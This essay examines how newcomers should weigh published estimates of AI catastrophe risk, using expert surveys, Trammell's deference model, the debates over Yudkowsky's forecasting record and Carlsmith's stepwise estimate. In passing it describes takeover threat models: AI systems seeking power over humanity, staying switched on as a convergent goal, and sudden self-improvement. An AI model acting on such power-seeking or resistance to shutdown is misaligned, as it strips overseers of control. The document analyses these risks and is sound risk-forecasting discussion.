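Field's finding that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety is a weaker answer to Sempere than it first appears. Field asked experts how well they knew several terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well. Those who knew it better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

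Another term was "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some sceptics may not know the research, and might worry more if they did.

But selection could also explain why respondents who knew more about AI safety were more worried, since a researcher who finds the whole idea silly has no reason to read papers about instrumental convergence. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, and they had presumably applied because they were already concerned. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so whether better-informed people are more worried depends partly on the subject they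 are informed about.

*Ingroup Deference* (Trammell, 2023) makes a similar point about religion. Sikh scholars probably know the arguments for and against Sikhism better than anybody, but they shouldn't ignore everyone who hasn't studied them. So many people find Sikhism too implausible to look into that their lack of interest is some evidence against it. Trammell applies the same reasoning to Mark Zuckerberg, who has thought far less about AI risk than Yudkowsky. If Yudkowsky's decades of work make his warning strong evidence, then it is also significant that Zuckerberg has heard the warning and still isn't convinced. Zuckerberg's opinion might also deserve less weight because he runs a company that builds AI.

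Field's survey also included an experiment that could have separated learning from selection. Each expert read one of four randomly assigned short texts. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither extinction nor superhuman AI. Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the different texts had similar effects. Only 87 people completed this part, or about 22 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes. Years of study could easily have a larger effect. A better experiment would be to pay randomly chosen AI researchers to spend a month on the best arguments from both sides, and then compare their estimates with those of researchers who hadn't been chosen.

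### Where a researcher started

Without such an experiment, it can help to know what people believed before they studied the question. Trammell shows why with a small model. Half of the population are sceptics, who initially give some event a probability of 1/3, and the other half are enthusiasts, who start at 1/2. Nobody knows which starting point is better.

A researcher then investigates. Everyone agrees beforehand on what the research might show:

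- There is a 1/10 chance that it justifies raising one's probability by 1/6.
- There is a 1/10 chance that it justifies lowering it by 1/6.
- There is an 8/10 chance that it shows nothing useful.

Afterwards the researcher says 1/2. She could be a sceptic who found something, because 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, or an enthusiast who found nothing. The probabilities of these two stories are

sceptic who found something: 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20

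enthusiast who found nothing: 1/2 × 8/10 = 8/20

Outsiders should therefore consider it eight times as likely that she was an enthusiast all along as that she made a discovery. There is only a 1/9 chance that her estimate of 1/2 reflects a discovery that justifies adding 1/6, so they should raise their own probabilities by 1/9 × 1/6 = 1/54, or less than two percentage points.

Someone who has known her for years may also know where she started. The table shows what different onlookers should believe.

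| What the onlooker knows | Sceptical onlooker (starts at 33.3%) | Enthusiastic onlooker (starts at 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only that she says 1/2 | 35.2% | 51.9% |
| She started as a sceptic | 50% | 66.7% |
| She started as an enthusiast | 33.3% | 50% |

If she started as a sceptic, her friend should move by the full 1/6, nine times as far as the outsiders. Even a friend who can't decide between the two starting points can then say 50% without being overenthusiastic, because a sceptic should believe that after seeing her evidence. If she started as an enthusiast, her friend shouldn't move at all. A sceptical friend would then have a lower estimate than other sceptics, who give her some credit for a discovery she didn't make.

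Outsiders learn much more from a warning when the field mostly attracts people who don't expect to find a problem. Suppose 90% of the field's researchers start as enthusiasts. When a researcher gives an estimate of 1/2, the chance that she found something is only 1 in 73, and outsiders should move their own estimates by about 0.2 percentage points. If only 10% start as enthusiasts, the chance is 9 in 17, and outsiders should move theirs by almost 9 points.

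Trammell concludes from the model that a group's unusual estimate deserves more weight if its members reached it by learning, and less if they already held it when they joined. More precisely, the weight should depend on whether members learned more than outsiders would assume, since the outsiders' own estimates should already allow for the learning they know about.

Trammell would give effective altruists' estimates of AI risk only slightly more weight than other people's, because many of them were worried before there was much research, and later newcomers who found the idea crazy tended to leave. But Trammell thinks that research changed more minds than sceptics outside the community would guess. The same reasoning can favour low estimates. Trammell says effective altruists think an existential catastrophe from climate change is less likely than other people do because they have thought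 harder about such risks, which is a good reason to give their view extra weight.

Richard Ngo objected in the comments that a group's starting attitude can be valuable in itself. Effective altruists tend to be open to possibilities that sound like science fiction, and many of these have come true over the past decade. Trammell replied that outsiders can see this record too, so a member who gives it more weight than outsiders do has to explain why the outsiders are wrong. A member might reasonably answer that they know the record better because they have seen the predictions that never became famous. But they may also remember the successes better than the failures.

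### People who changed their minds

Trammell's clearest example of learning is personal. Trammell started with ordinary views about economic growth and, after a lot of research, came to take seriously the idea that AI could make growth explode. Tom Davidson, who wrote a long report on the subject for Open Philanthropy, also hadn't much believed the idea a few years earlier. People like this deserve more weight than someone who has expected a technological explosion since childhood, even if they all now give the same number.

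However, as Trammell acknowledges, Davidson's change of mind was never a secret, and investors could make a lot of money by finding out why believers believe. If investors' forecasts still differ greatly from believers' forecasts, the believers' reasons may be less convincing than they seem to the believers themselves. Or the possibility may have seemed too remote for a bank to pay someone to read the report.

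The rule also applies to people who have become less worried. In the model, if a researcher ends at 1/3 and you know that she started as an enthusiast, you should lower your own probability by 1/6. An estimate can therefore be evidence for the opposite of what a newcomer expects. If a researcher has gone from 90% to 60% after years of studying the problem, her evidence is a reason to worry less, even though 60% is still frightening, whereas the evidence of someone who has gone from 1% to 10% is a reason to worry more. A newcomer who copies the 60% adopts the first researcher's starting point as well as what she has learned since.

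Sempere lowered the estimate to about 10%, partly out of distrust of the rationalist community. That distrust may justify giving the community's estimates less weight, but it is little evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Sempere also wanted to give some weight to a feeling of unease, apart from any argument, and warned that putting it into words might produce rationalisations. Someone who already distrusts the community has less to learn from Sempere's 10% than someone who has been taking its estimates at face value.

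The model assumes that people change their minds only when the evidence justifies it, but a student may go from 5% to 50% just because all their new friends say 50%. So it helps to ask people what they thought before they got involved and what changed their mind. Reading the results of an experiment is a better reason than moving to Berkeley. However, people don't always remember accurately, and few wrote down their first estimate.

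Newcomers also hear more from people whose estimates rose than from people whose estimates fell. Someone who goes from 5% to 50% may start a new career and give talks about it, while someone who goes from 50% to 5% will often just stop coming to meetings. In a worried group, nearly everyone who describes a change of mind will therefore have raised their estimate, even if just as many people have lowered theirs. Finding out how many people changed their minds in each direction would require tracking down those who left.

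## Whether a pioneer's pessimism deserves extra weight

In June 2022, Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* against giving extra weight to Yudkowsky's estimate that the probability of extinction is above 95%. Giving it extra weight seems natural because Yudkowsky has probably spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else, and he developed many of the arguments that newcomers now read. Several AI safety researchers joined the long discussion that followed. Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him, so the debate was about how his readers should treat his number.

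### The case against extra weight

Garfinkel agrees that newcomers should take notice when someone they respect has studied a danger for years and expects the worst. But he thinks Yudkowsky's record of predicting technology is mixed at best, and that Yudkowsky's mistakes tend to be dramatic claims made with too much confidence. Garfinkel thinks this record cancels out the advantage of Yudkowsky's long experience, and that readers should therefore give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who has spent a lot of time on AI risk.

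The oldest example concerns nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010". He expected people to misuse it and destroy the world unless a superintelligence came first. Garfinkel believes this fear was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first tried to build a superintelligence itself. Anyone can check that this kind of nanotechnology didn't arrive by 2010. People who predict extinction can only ever be seen to be wrong, since nobody would survive a correct prediction, but that doesn't excuse a wrong date for the arrival of a technology.

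In 2001, Yudkowsky thought his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, "probably around 2008 or 2010". His institute also worked on a programming language called Flare, and promised it would let programmers solve problems they couldn't realistically solve in any other language. Garfinkel hadn't studied this work closely, but knew of nothing important that anyone had built on it.

Another example is Yudkowsky's debate with Robin Hanson, which began on Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and led to a live event in June 2011, according to the LessWrong guide *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" means a sudden jump in which an AI improves itself and leaves everyone else behind within weeks or hours. Yudkowsky pictured a small team using a few deep insights and little computing power to build such an AI, like "a brain in a box in a basement". Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky needed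 much stronger arguments for such an extreme prediction.

Garfinkel is a little unfair to Yudkowsky here. He writes that Yudkowsky suggested the economy might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week, but it was Hanson who brought up that figure. Yudkowsky answered that it "doesn't sound right" except at the very end, after the AI has nanotechnology. Garfinkel quotes this answer in a footnote and replies that even ten orders of magnitude would be extreme.

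By the early 2010s, Yudkowsky's p(doom) was around 50%. Garfinkel considers this overconfident too, because the arguments of the time had large gaps and mostly relied on a sudden takeoff, which many researchers later came to doubt. But this example is evidence of overconfidence only to people who already find the arguments weak. Garfinkel's own estimate in 2022 was in the low-to-mid single digits for this century. A reader who thinks the risk is 50% would consider Yudkowsky's forecast accurate.

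### What Garfinkel conceded

Garfinkel admitted from the start that the examples were cherry-picked and that a full review would be more favorable to Yudkowsky. Cherry-picking can make even a good forecaster look bad. If someone makes 200 predictions with 90% confidence and 90% of them come true, they are perfectly calibrated, but a critic can still list 20 confident mistakes.

Garfinkel's defence was that Yudkowsky often draws attention to his successes and that new members of the community rarely hear about his failures. In reflections added after the discussion, Garfinkel said he had originally planned to argue that a dramatic and overconfident belief guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. That would have been a stronger argument, because a critic can't choose which beliefs guided someone's career. Garfinkel dropped it after realising that the examples might be a biased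 sample.

Garfinkel's most important concession was that he had not supported his main claim well enough. He had given some evidence of Yudkowsky's overconfidence but had hardly weighed it against the reasons for trusting a pioneer. It would have been better to defend the claim properly, or to present the examples only as evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

Garfinkel still thought they revealed a substantial bias. When one critic compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high school essay, Garfinkel replied that very few people that age decide a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, start an organisation to prevent it and spend years on the work.

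### Original ideas and accurate numbers

Richard Ngo also thought that many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight, but he downvoted the post. He thought that people who break new ground will inevitably have mixed track records, and that researchers with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made big claims. He also said that the effective altruism community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, which he considered better evidence than anything in the post.

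Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and giving accurate probabilities are different abilities. The first person to take the covid lab leak theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Or suppose somebody said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. When Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their own, much lower estimates. They moved towards the person who gave the warning, but this doesn't show that 50% was ever reasonable. (The five years have since passed without such a war.)

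Garfinkel would still usually defer a bit more to pioneers, other things being equal. But pioneers can become attached to their theories, and some people are early only because they are too confident. People who are persuaded later have at least shown that they can change their minds. Garfinkel's example is Holden Karnofsky, who publicly dismissed the danger from AI before taking it seriously.

By this standard Yudkowsky also deserves some credit, because he set out to build a superintelligence and only later concluded that it would probably kill everyone. Trammell's model supports this, because in it a researcher's starting point matters. However, Yudkowsky already expected some technology to cause extinction soon, so he mainly changed his mind about which technology would cause it.

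Garfinkel and Ngo both think Yudkowsky is overconfident. Garfinkel would give his views about as much weight as those of other established researchers, while Ngo would first correct for the overconfidence and then give the corrected view much more weight than most people's. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had been the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk between about 2004 and 2014, but advised readers to think "we're probably doomed" rather than "99% chance of doom".

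Ngo also suspected that people were comparing different kinds of estimate. Yudkowsky may state his independent impression, while more cautious researchers state their all-things-considered credences, which take other people's views into account. The cautious researchers will tend to look better calibrated, even if they know less. Listeners who trust them more for this reason will be deferring to people who are themselves deferring to others.

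### How much depends on the number

Ngo thought the exact figure rarely matters. If Yudkowsky is 90% sure of a claim and should be 45% sure, a project that depends on it is half as valuable as he thinks. Funders usually face much larger uncertainties. Ngo saw the main benefit of deferring as learning which ideas to take seriously.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disagreed, and gave the example of work to prevent pandemics that could cause extinction. Such work only saves humanity if AI doesn't destroy it anyway. If p(doom) is 99.99%, humanity survives AI in 1 case out of 10,000, and preventing pandemics loses nearly all of its long-term value. If p(doom) is 50%, it loses only half. The second person should therefore value the work 5,000 times as highly as the first:

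(1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.9999) = 0.5 / 0.0001 = 5,000

Shah had heard the 99.99% figure only second-hand. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was around 95%, and that he used the more extreme figure for the chance of doom "without miracles", meaning if none of his claims turns out too pessimistic. Using 95% reduces the factor from 5,000 to 10.

Ngo did a different calculation, about whether to fund an organisation that would help Yudkowsky do more work. Ngo assumed that its value depends mainly on whether a few key claims behind his research are right. Suppose Yudkowsky considers them 90% likely, while Ngo and all other researchers say 10%. Someone who gives Yudkowsky no special weight will use a probability of about 0.1. Someone who thinks he is twice as confident as he should be, and gives this corrected view 30% of the weight, gets

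0.3 × (0.9 × 0.5) + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

The organisation then looks about twice as valuable, which is a small difference by the standards of charity funding.

Shah objected that this method would make almost any two options look similar. If one person is 70% sure that supporters of deworming programmes are right and another is 50% sure, the method implies that their estimates of deworming's value differ by a factor of only 1.4, which Shah thought was clearly wrong.

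Part of the dispute disappears once we separate an estimate from the weight people give it. Shah compared people who fully accept two different estimates, while Ngo compared people who give Yudkowsky different amounts of weight. The table applies both comparisons to a newcomer whose other sources average 50%, and shows how much of the value of pandemic work remains relative to giving Yudkowsky no weight.

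| Weight on Yudkowsky | Value left if he says 95% | Value left if he says 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 73% | 70% |
| 90% | 19% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 0.02% |

If a newcomer gives the pioneer's estimate a weight of 30%, it hardly matters whether the pioneer means 95% or 99.99%. Even at a weight of 90%, the difference changes the newcomer's estimated chance of avoiding catastrophe by only a factor of two. But for someone who has borrowed the number outright, it changes that chance by a factor of 500, from 5% to 0.01%.

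Another commenter pointed out that nuclear weapons policy often carries a risk of war whichever option a government chooses, and that AI safety involves similar trade-offs. In such cases, changing an estimate by even a factor of two could turn a good plan into a harmful one.

### Deferring to a whole worldview

This dispute led Ngo to propose deferring to advice instead of credences. Ngo pictures a parliament in which each worldview's representatives get votes according to how useful its advice has been. The representatives then bargain, and each group gets its way on the questions it cares about most. Those representing Yudkowsky's view might win a share of the most promising new researchers' study time, but they wouldn't get all the money for preventing pandemics.

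Overconfident people can still do well under this system. Someone who sees a 90% chance of a dangerous technology arriving within ten years will probably recommend preparing for it, and so will someone who sees a 50% chance. Ngo would therefore give more weight to whether a person's past predictions were new and pointed in the right direction than to their exact probabilities. Ngo admits that nobody has worked out how to specify the bargaining in general.

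Shah found the parliament reasonable but thought the weights mattered a lot. If the people who run fellowships raised Yudkowsky's weight from 10% to 20%, they would send 20 of every 100 newcomers, instead of 10, to study his approach. Shah also doubted that anyone could measure how useful Yudkowsky's past advice had been. It probably led people to work on AI safety earlier, but Shah had heard several machine learning researchers dismiss the subject as something like "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky".

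A reader of Ngo's post on worldviews preferred working out the model behind Yudkowsky's conclusions to treating him as a black box that produces predictions and advice. Ngo replied that people who combine models in this way soon run into contradictions. Christiano, for example, thinks the problem can be solved in ways that Yudkowsky's model seems to rule out, and it is hard to tell which of them is wrong. A beginner who could tell would have little need to defer to either.

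### How the forecasts have held up

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review posted on LessWrong in 2023, searched about 700 pages of the debate for predictions to check against later events. The table gives its main verdicts.

| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Closer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
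| Which will come first, AI or scanned human brains running on computers? | AI | Scanned brains, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs become more alike | Hanson |
| Will an improvement to one system help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| Does AI need vast computing power? | No, a 2008 desktop could probably run a human-level mind | Yes, along with a lot of knowledge | Hanson |
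| Does AI need the knowledge that people have built up? | Not much | Yes | Unclear |
| Does progress come from a few big insights? | Yes, perhaps ten | No, from many small ones | Unclear |

The evidence on whether AI needs human knowledge to become capable is mixed. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at the board game Go without studying any human games, as Yudkowsky would have expected, but language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

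Overall, the reviewer thought Hanson had done a little better, but could see a case for a draw or a clear win for Hanson. Yudkowsky has said that he did better, and some commenters agreed. One would have given Yudkowsky the row on sharing knowledge, because developers mostly train new systems from scratch. Another argued that researchers in 2008 would have made more progress with today's algorithms than with today's chips. A third remarked that "it might have been astrology the whole time" if people still seriously dispute how a prediction turned out once its time has passed.

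The main prediction in the debate, that a single AI would make a sudden jump, is still untested as of December 2026. But the leading systems come from large companies with huge amounts of computing power rather than from small teams.

Yudkowsky's clearest success was against Christiano, whom *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes as Hanson's successor in arguing for gradual progress. In late 2021 they discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded his own estimate as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%. In 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that the prediction had come true.

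Christiano had offered Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit" if an AI won. Yudkowsky had given that result twice the probability that Christiano had, so a person who trusted them equally beforehand should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI had won, Christiano would have gained only a factor of 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1. But Christiano considered it reasonable not to update much, because neither had thought carefully about the question.

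The result doesn't show that Yudkowsky is an unusually good forecaster. He too thought a gold medal was unlikely, and one commenter believed that most people in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. A reader who said 30% should get nearly twice as much credit as Yudkowsky. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) also points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. Christiano might have won if the problems had been harder.

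Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. By November 2026 he was warning of a 10% chance of AI takeover within a year. He has become more alarmed, but as with Garfinkel's example of nuclear war, a shift toward Yudkowsky's view doesn't show that the 95% estimate was right.

MIRI is now less specific about timing than Yudkowsky was in 2001. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), updated in December 2025, doesn't rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but says MIRI would be only "moderately surprised" if such AI were still two decades away. MIRI's research scientists remain confident about the outcome, and expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. We would know this prediction was wrong if such an AI arrived by 2030 and people were fine for years afterwards.

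In October 2026, Tech Times' *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* reported that Nate Soares had paid nothing into a retirement account for ten years and thinks AI could cause extinction within another ten. Not saving for retirement is good evidence that Soares is sincere, but it has no bearing on whether the forecast is accurate.

Newcomers who want a worried forecaster with a more checkable record could look at Daniel Kokotajlo. In August 2021, before ChatGPT, he published the essay "What 2026 Looks Like". Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) calls its predictions "frighteningly accurate". One successful essay could partly be luck, and magazines have less reason to revisit forgotten ones. Being right about what AI can do also doesn't make a forecaster right about whether it will kill everyone, although it is more relevant than a forecast about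 nanotechnology.

### The same standards for an optimist

Hanson was also early and original, and he has been less worried than Yudkowsky. His record is mixed too. He was too hopeful about Cyc, and he wrote a book about a world of scanned brains that still seems far off. But he was largely right about computing power and about improvements spreading from one system to another. The reviewer of the debate credits this to his reliance on economic ideas whose predictions had already held up. By Garfinkel's standard, Hanson's estimate deserves about as much weight as any other informed person's. Under Ngo's approach, we would take Hanson's economic arguments seriously and correct for any overconfidence.

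A newcomer would first have to find out what Hanson's estimate is. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* originally gave his p(doom) as below 1%. One commenter replied that Hanson had put human extinction at about 30% within a year of human-level AI. Another noted that some people welcome a future in which AI systems replace humans and settle the stars, while others would call it doom. Someone who borrows the lower figure may therefore unknowingly adopt an opinion about which futures are good.

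LeCun helped to develop modern AI, so there is good reason to think he understands how it works. But Garfinkel's distinction between having original ideas and giving accurate probabilities applies to him too, and he could be as attached to his life's work as Yudkowsky is to his theory. He is also extremely confident, putting the probability of catastrophe at less than 0.01%.

Ngo's method of halving a probability to correct for overconfidence doesn't work for both Yudkowsky and LeCun. It would turn Yudkowsky's 95% p(doom) into 47.5%. But LeCun is at least 99.99% sure there won't be a catastrophe, and halving that would give him a p(doom) of about 50%, which is absurd.

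Taking the square root of the odds treats the two estimates more evenly. Yudkowsky's 95% is odds of 19 to 1, and the square root of 19 is about 4.4, so his corrected odds are 4.4 to 1, or 81%. LeCun's 0.01% is odds of 1 to 9,999, which become about 1 to 100, or 1%. This assumes that both are overconfident to the same degree and that the correction should pull them towards 50%, and a newcomer might reject either assumption. The corrected estimates are still 80 percentage points apart.

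## Forming one's own view, and how it can end in another borrowed number

Newcomers who can't decide whether to trust Yudkowsky, LeCun or somebody in between are often told to think the question through for themselves. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Nanda recalls getting this advice while entering the field and finding it so stressful that he almost gave up. People told him to form an inside view, which he takes to mean a clear argument that leads from reasonable beliefs about the world to a conclusion, such as that AI safety is worth working on, without relying on anyone's authority.

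Nanda still recommends trying to form one's own view, with reservations. Katja Grace, who runs the surveys of AI researchers, is keener. In a 2023 talk she worked out an estimate in front of her audience, then told them not to give it much attention, because she wanted them to make their own guess before mixing in other people's. Joey Savoie (2022), in *Deference Culture in EA*, complains that even people deeply involved in effective altruism often choose a cause or a career by deferring to others, without looking into the question themselves.

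### What the advice is for

Nanda is unconvinced by the obvious reason to form your own view, which is to get a more accurate one. He can easily find people who are smarter than he is and have thought about a problem for longer. In a follow-up, *Concrete Advice for Forming Inside Views on AI Safety*, he suggests two crude alternatives. You could list your five favourite alignment researchers and take a majority vote on every question, or pick one of the five at random and believe everything they believe. He predicts that deferring like this would be more accurate than the vast majority of inside views, because an inside view feels true whether or not it is. Many people hold views that contradict each other, and they all find their own compelling.

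Nobody has tested this prediction, and testing it for p(doom) would be hard because, as Scribner noted, there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Nanda's method also has a weakness on this question. Many people become alignment researchers because they are already worried about AI, so a vote among five of them will probably produce a high estimate.

A view of your own is more clearly useful for research. Rohin Shah, commenting on Nanda's follow-up, considered this the main reason to have one. In Shah's example, Bob, a newcomer, asks Alice, an expert, what to work on. She says "robustness", meaning AI systems that keep working properly in unfamiliar situations. Alice has a detailed picture of how robustness would make AI safer, but Bob doesn't. If he starts a robustness project anyway, he may have a 1% chance of making useful progress, compared with 50% on a different problem he has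 thought hard about. He should then choose the second problem unless progress on robustness is worth fifty times as much, even if he would bet that Alice is right about which problem matters more.

Nanda makes a similar point with the example of ten good researchers who all believe different things. If he trusts them equally, his all-things-considered view should give each a 10% chance of being right. But he would get much more done by choosing one at random, adopting that person's views completely and working on their research agenda. He would then be working from a view he thinks is 90% likely to be wrong, so a p(doom) taken from it would be a poor guide for anyone else.

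Independent views also improve the pool of opinion. A newcomer may be less accurate than an expert, but will make different mistakes and may notice something everyone else has missed. Nanda agrees, but wouldn't spend more than 5% of his effort on this. The benefit depends on people bringing new evidence or arguments.

Motivation matters most to Nanda, because he finds it hard to work on something he doesn't believe in. Grace's audience described a related benefit, most often saying that her talk helped them feel they could think about these things themselves. She compared this to looking at modern art and deciding that your five-year-old could do it. Someone who has felt helpless about AI may feel much better after working out their own estimate in a spreadsheet, even if it is no more accurate than the one they started with.

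### Multiplying the steps

People usually form an estimate by splitting the risk into steps, giving each step a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the probabilities. Nanda calls this "zooming in". You open one black box and find several smaller ones, then open those.

Many of these attempts resemble *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asked how likely AI systems were to take power from humanity by 2070.

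| Step, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier steps happen |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that make plans, understand power and beat the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
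| This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the estimate to over 10%. Raising the first five probabilities modestly, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, is enough to double the result. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. Even Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on mood.

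Carlsmith warns about several problems with the method. People may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they rate the later ones as less likely than they should. They may also hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps lowers the answer. For example, ten steps at 90% each give only 35%. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the "multiple stage fallacy". A catastrophe could also happen without all six steps, so the product is a lower limit on the total risk. But someone who just guesses the final number may overlook how many things have to go wrong.

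As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three steps (65%, 35% and 20%) and got about 5% again. He also tried versions that asked how likely things were to go well. He didn't think this removed much of the bias, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six steps.

Other people split the question differently. Grace imagined all the thinking that future AI systems will do and asked how much of it would serve bad goals. With inputs she described as made up, more thinking went towards bad futures than good ones in 27% of possible worlds. She then allowed for complications, such as AI systems with different bad goals getting in each other's way, and reached 18% or 19%. *Are we locked into P(doom)* describes an attempt that started with three necessary conditions for AI to cause existential harm. These soon grew into a tree with over a dozen parts, and the attempt stalled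 on questions such as what counts as a goal and whether an AI system that is merely indifferent to people counts as misaligned.

### Four numbers from one podcast

Nadia wants her own p(doom), so she listens to a podcast interview with a worried researcher and writes down the researcher's four probabilities: 95% that somebody builds a superintelligence, 90% that it has dangerous goals, 90% that nobody corrects it in time and 90% that the result is a permanent disaster. She multiplies them and gets 69%.

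This estimate is borrowed, because she would have a different answer if the guest had given different probabilities. She may still honestly call it her own, since she chose to split the question up, did the arithmetic herself and never heard the guest say "69%".

Nadia then spends several weeks on the third step. She reads about how companies test their models, looks for the best arguments on both sides, and decides that the chance that nobody corrects the system in time is only 50%. Her estimate falls to 38%. The table also shows the estimate she would have reached with the same research if she had taken the other three numbers from a calmer guest.

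| Source of the numbers | Calculation | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| All from the worried guest | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 69% |
| Third step from Nadia, the rest from the worried guest | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 38% |
| Third step from Nadia, the rest from a calmer guest | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 9% |

Her research was worth doing, since it nearly halved her estimate. But her estimate is still either 38% or 9%, depending on which podcast she chose. The borrowed numbers also limit what she can conclude from her own work. With the calmer guest's numbers, her estimate could not exceed 17.5%, even if she became certain that nobody would correct the system.

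If Nadia has time to research only one more step, she should probably pick the one informed people disagree about most. Halving any of the four numbers halves the result, so all four steps count equally in the arithmetic. But if the experts she trusts all put one step between 90% and 95%, reading more about it is unlikely to change her answer much. If they put another between 10% and 90%, reading about that one could change her answer by a factor of nine.

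### Borrowing the framework

A newcomer can also choose every number but borrow the steps of the calculation from someone else. In June 2025, a blogger named Liam debated Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that AI kills everyone within our lifetimes. Shapira had made a list of 11 claims called the "Doom Train", including "AI won't be a physical threat" and "Intelligence yields moral goodness". The idea is that anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one of them. Liam gave each claim a probability, multiplied the chances that they were false, and got a p(doom) of about 37.5%. A year later, he updated his numbers and got 42.2%, as he explains in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026).

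Liam chose these inputs himself and gives reasons for many of them. But a list of 11 claims strongly affects the answer. Someone who gives every claim a 5% chance of being true gets a p(doom) of 57%. At 10% each it is 31%, and at 20% each it is 9%. Many people can't clearly tell a 5% chance from a 20% chance for a claim they find implausible, so their answer may depend mostly on how many claims there are.

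A list may also leave out somebody's main reason for hope, or include things that don't belong. The last claim on Shapira's list is "AI doomerism is bad epistemology", meaning that people who expect doom reason badly. They could still be right, so the claim doesn't describe a way for humanity to survive. A newcomer could write down their own reasons for optimism and pessimism, then check whether someone else's framework has room for each one before filling it in.

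### Choosing the calmer number

In 2025, Liam thought 37.5% was far too high. He adjusted it to 3.38% based on several considerations, including superforecasters' low estimates and the apparent lack of concern among people with inside knowledge. An earlier version of the post had the title *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*. Shapira writes in the notes to *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* that Liam revised these adjustments during a podcast debate and went from about 3% to 8%.

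By 2026, Liam had decided that most of the adjustments were a mistake. He kept only the superforecasters, whose median chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.88% in a survey that May and June. He gave them a weight of 60%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

His final estimate was now five times as high, although his own calculation had risen by less than five percentage points. With the old adjustments, the final estimate would have risen from 3.38% to only about 4%. Liam says that most of the increase came from deferring less, and that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary. He also mentions that he could have combined the numbers on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the log odds with the same weights would have given about 5% instead of 17%.

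Rechecking a calculation is reasonable when the answer looks wrong, but people can also go looking for an expert who will give them the answer they want. Suppose Oscar gets 69% from the same podcast as Nadia and can't sleep. He reads until he finds LeCun's figure of almost zero, adopts it and tells his friends that he has stopped following the doomers and started thinking for himself. He has only changed whom he follows, and he chose LeCun because the figure frightened him less. Someone who thinks people with low estimates are complacent could make the opposite switch for an equally bad reason. One precaution is to decide how much you trust each source before you look at its estimate.

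### Pressure to have a view

Nanda came to believe that relying on cleverer people's judgement when choosing what to work on was "bad and low-status". He thought that before graduating he had to work out for himself whether AI safety was a real problem and which research would help. He also describes the trap of assuming that everyone who seems confident has an excellent inside view, so forming one must be easy. Many of them may be deferring too. Someone who feels pressure to have their own view has a good reason to present a borrowed estimate, such as 40%, as their own.

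The pressure can also lead newcomers to collect other people's conclusions. In *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), Benson-Tilsen describes mentoring people who went around workshops asking established experts what was important and what to work on. He tried to show them that they were "downloading a consensus to defer to", but never worked out how.

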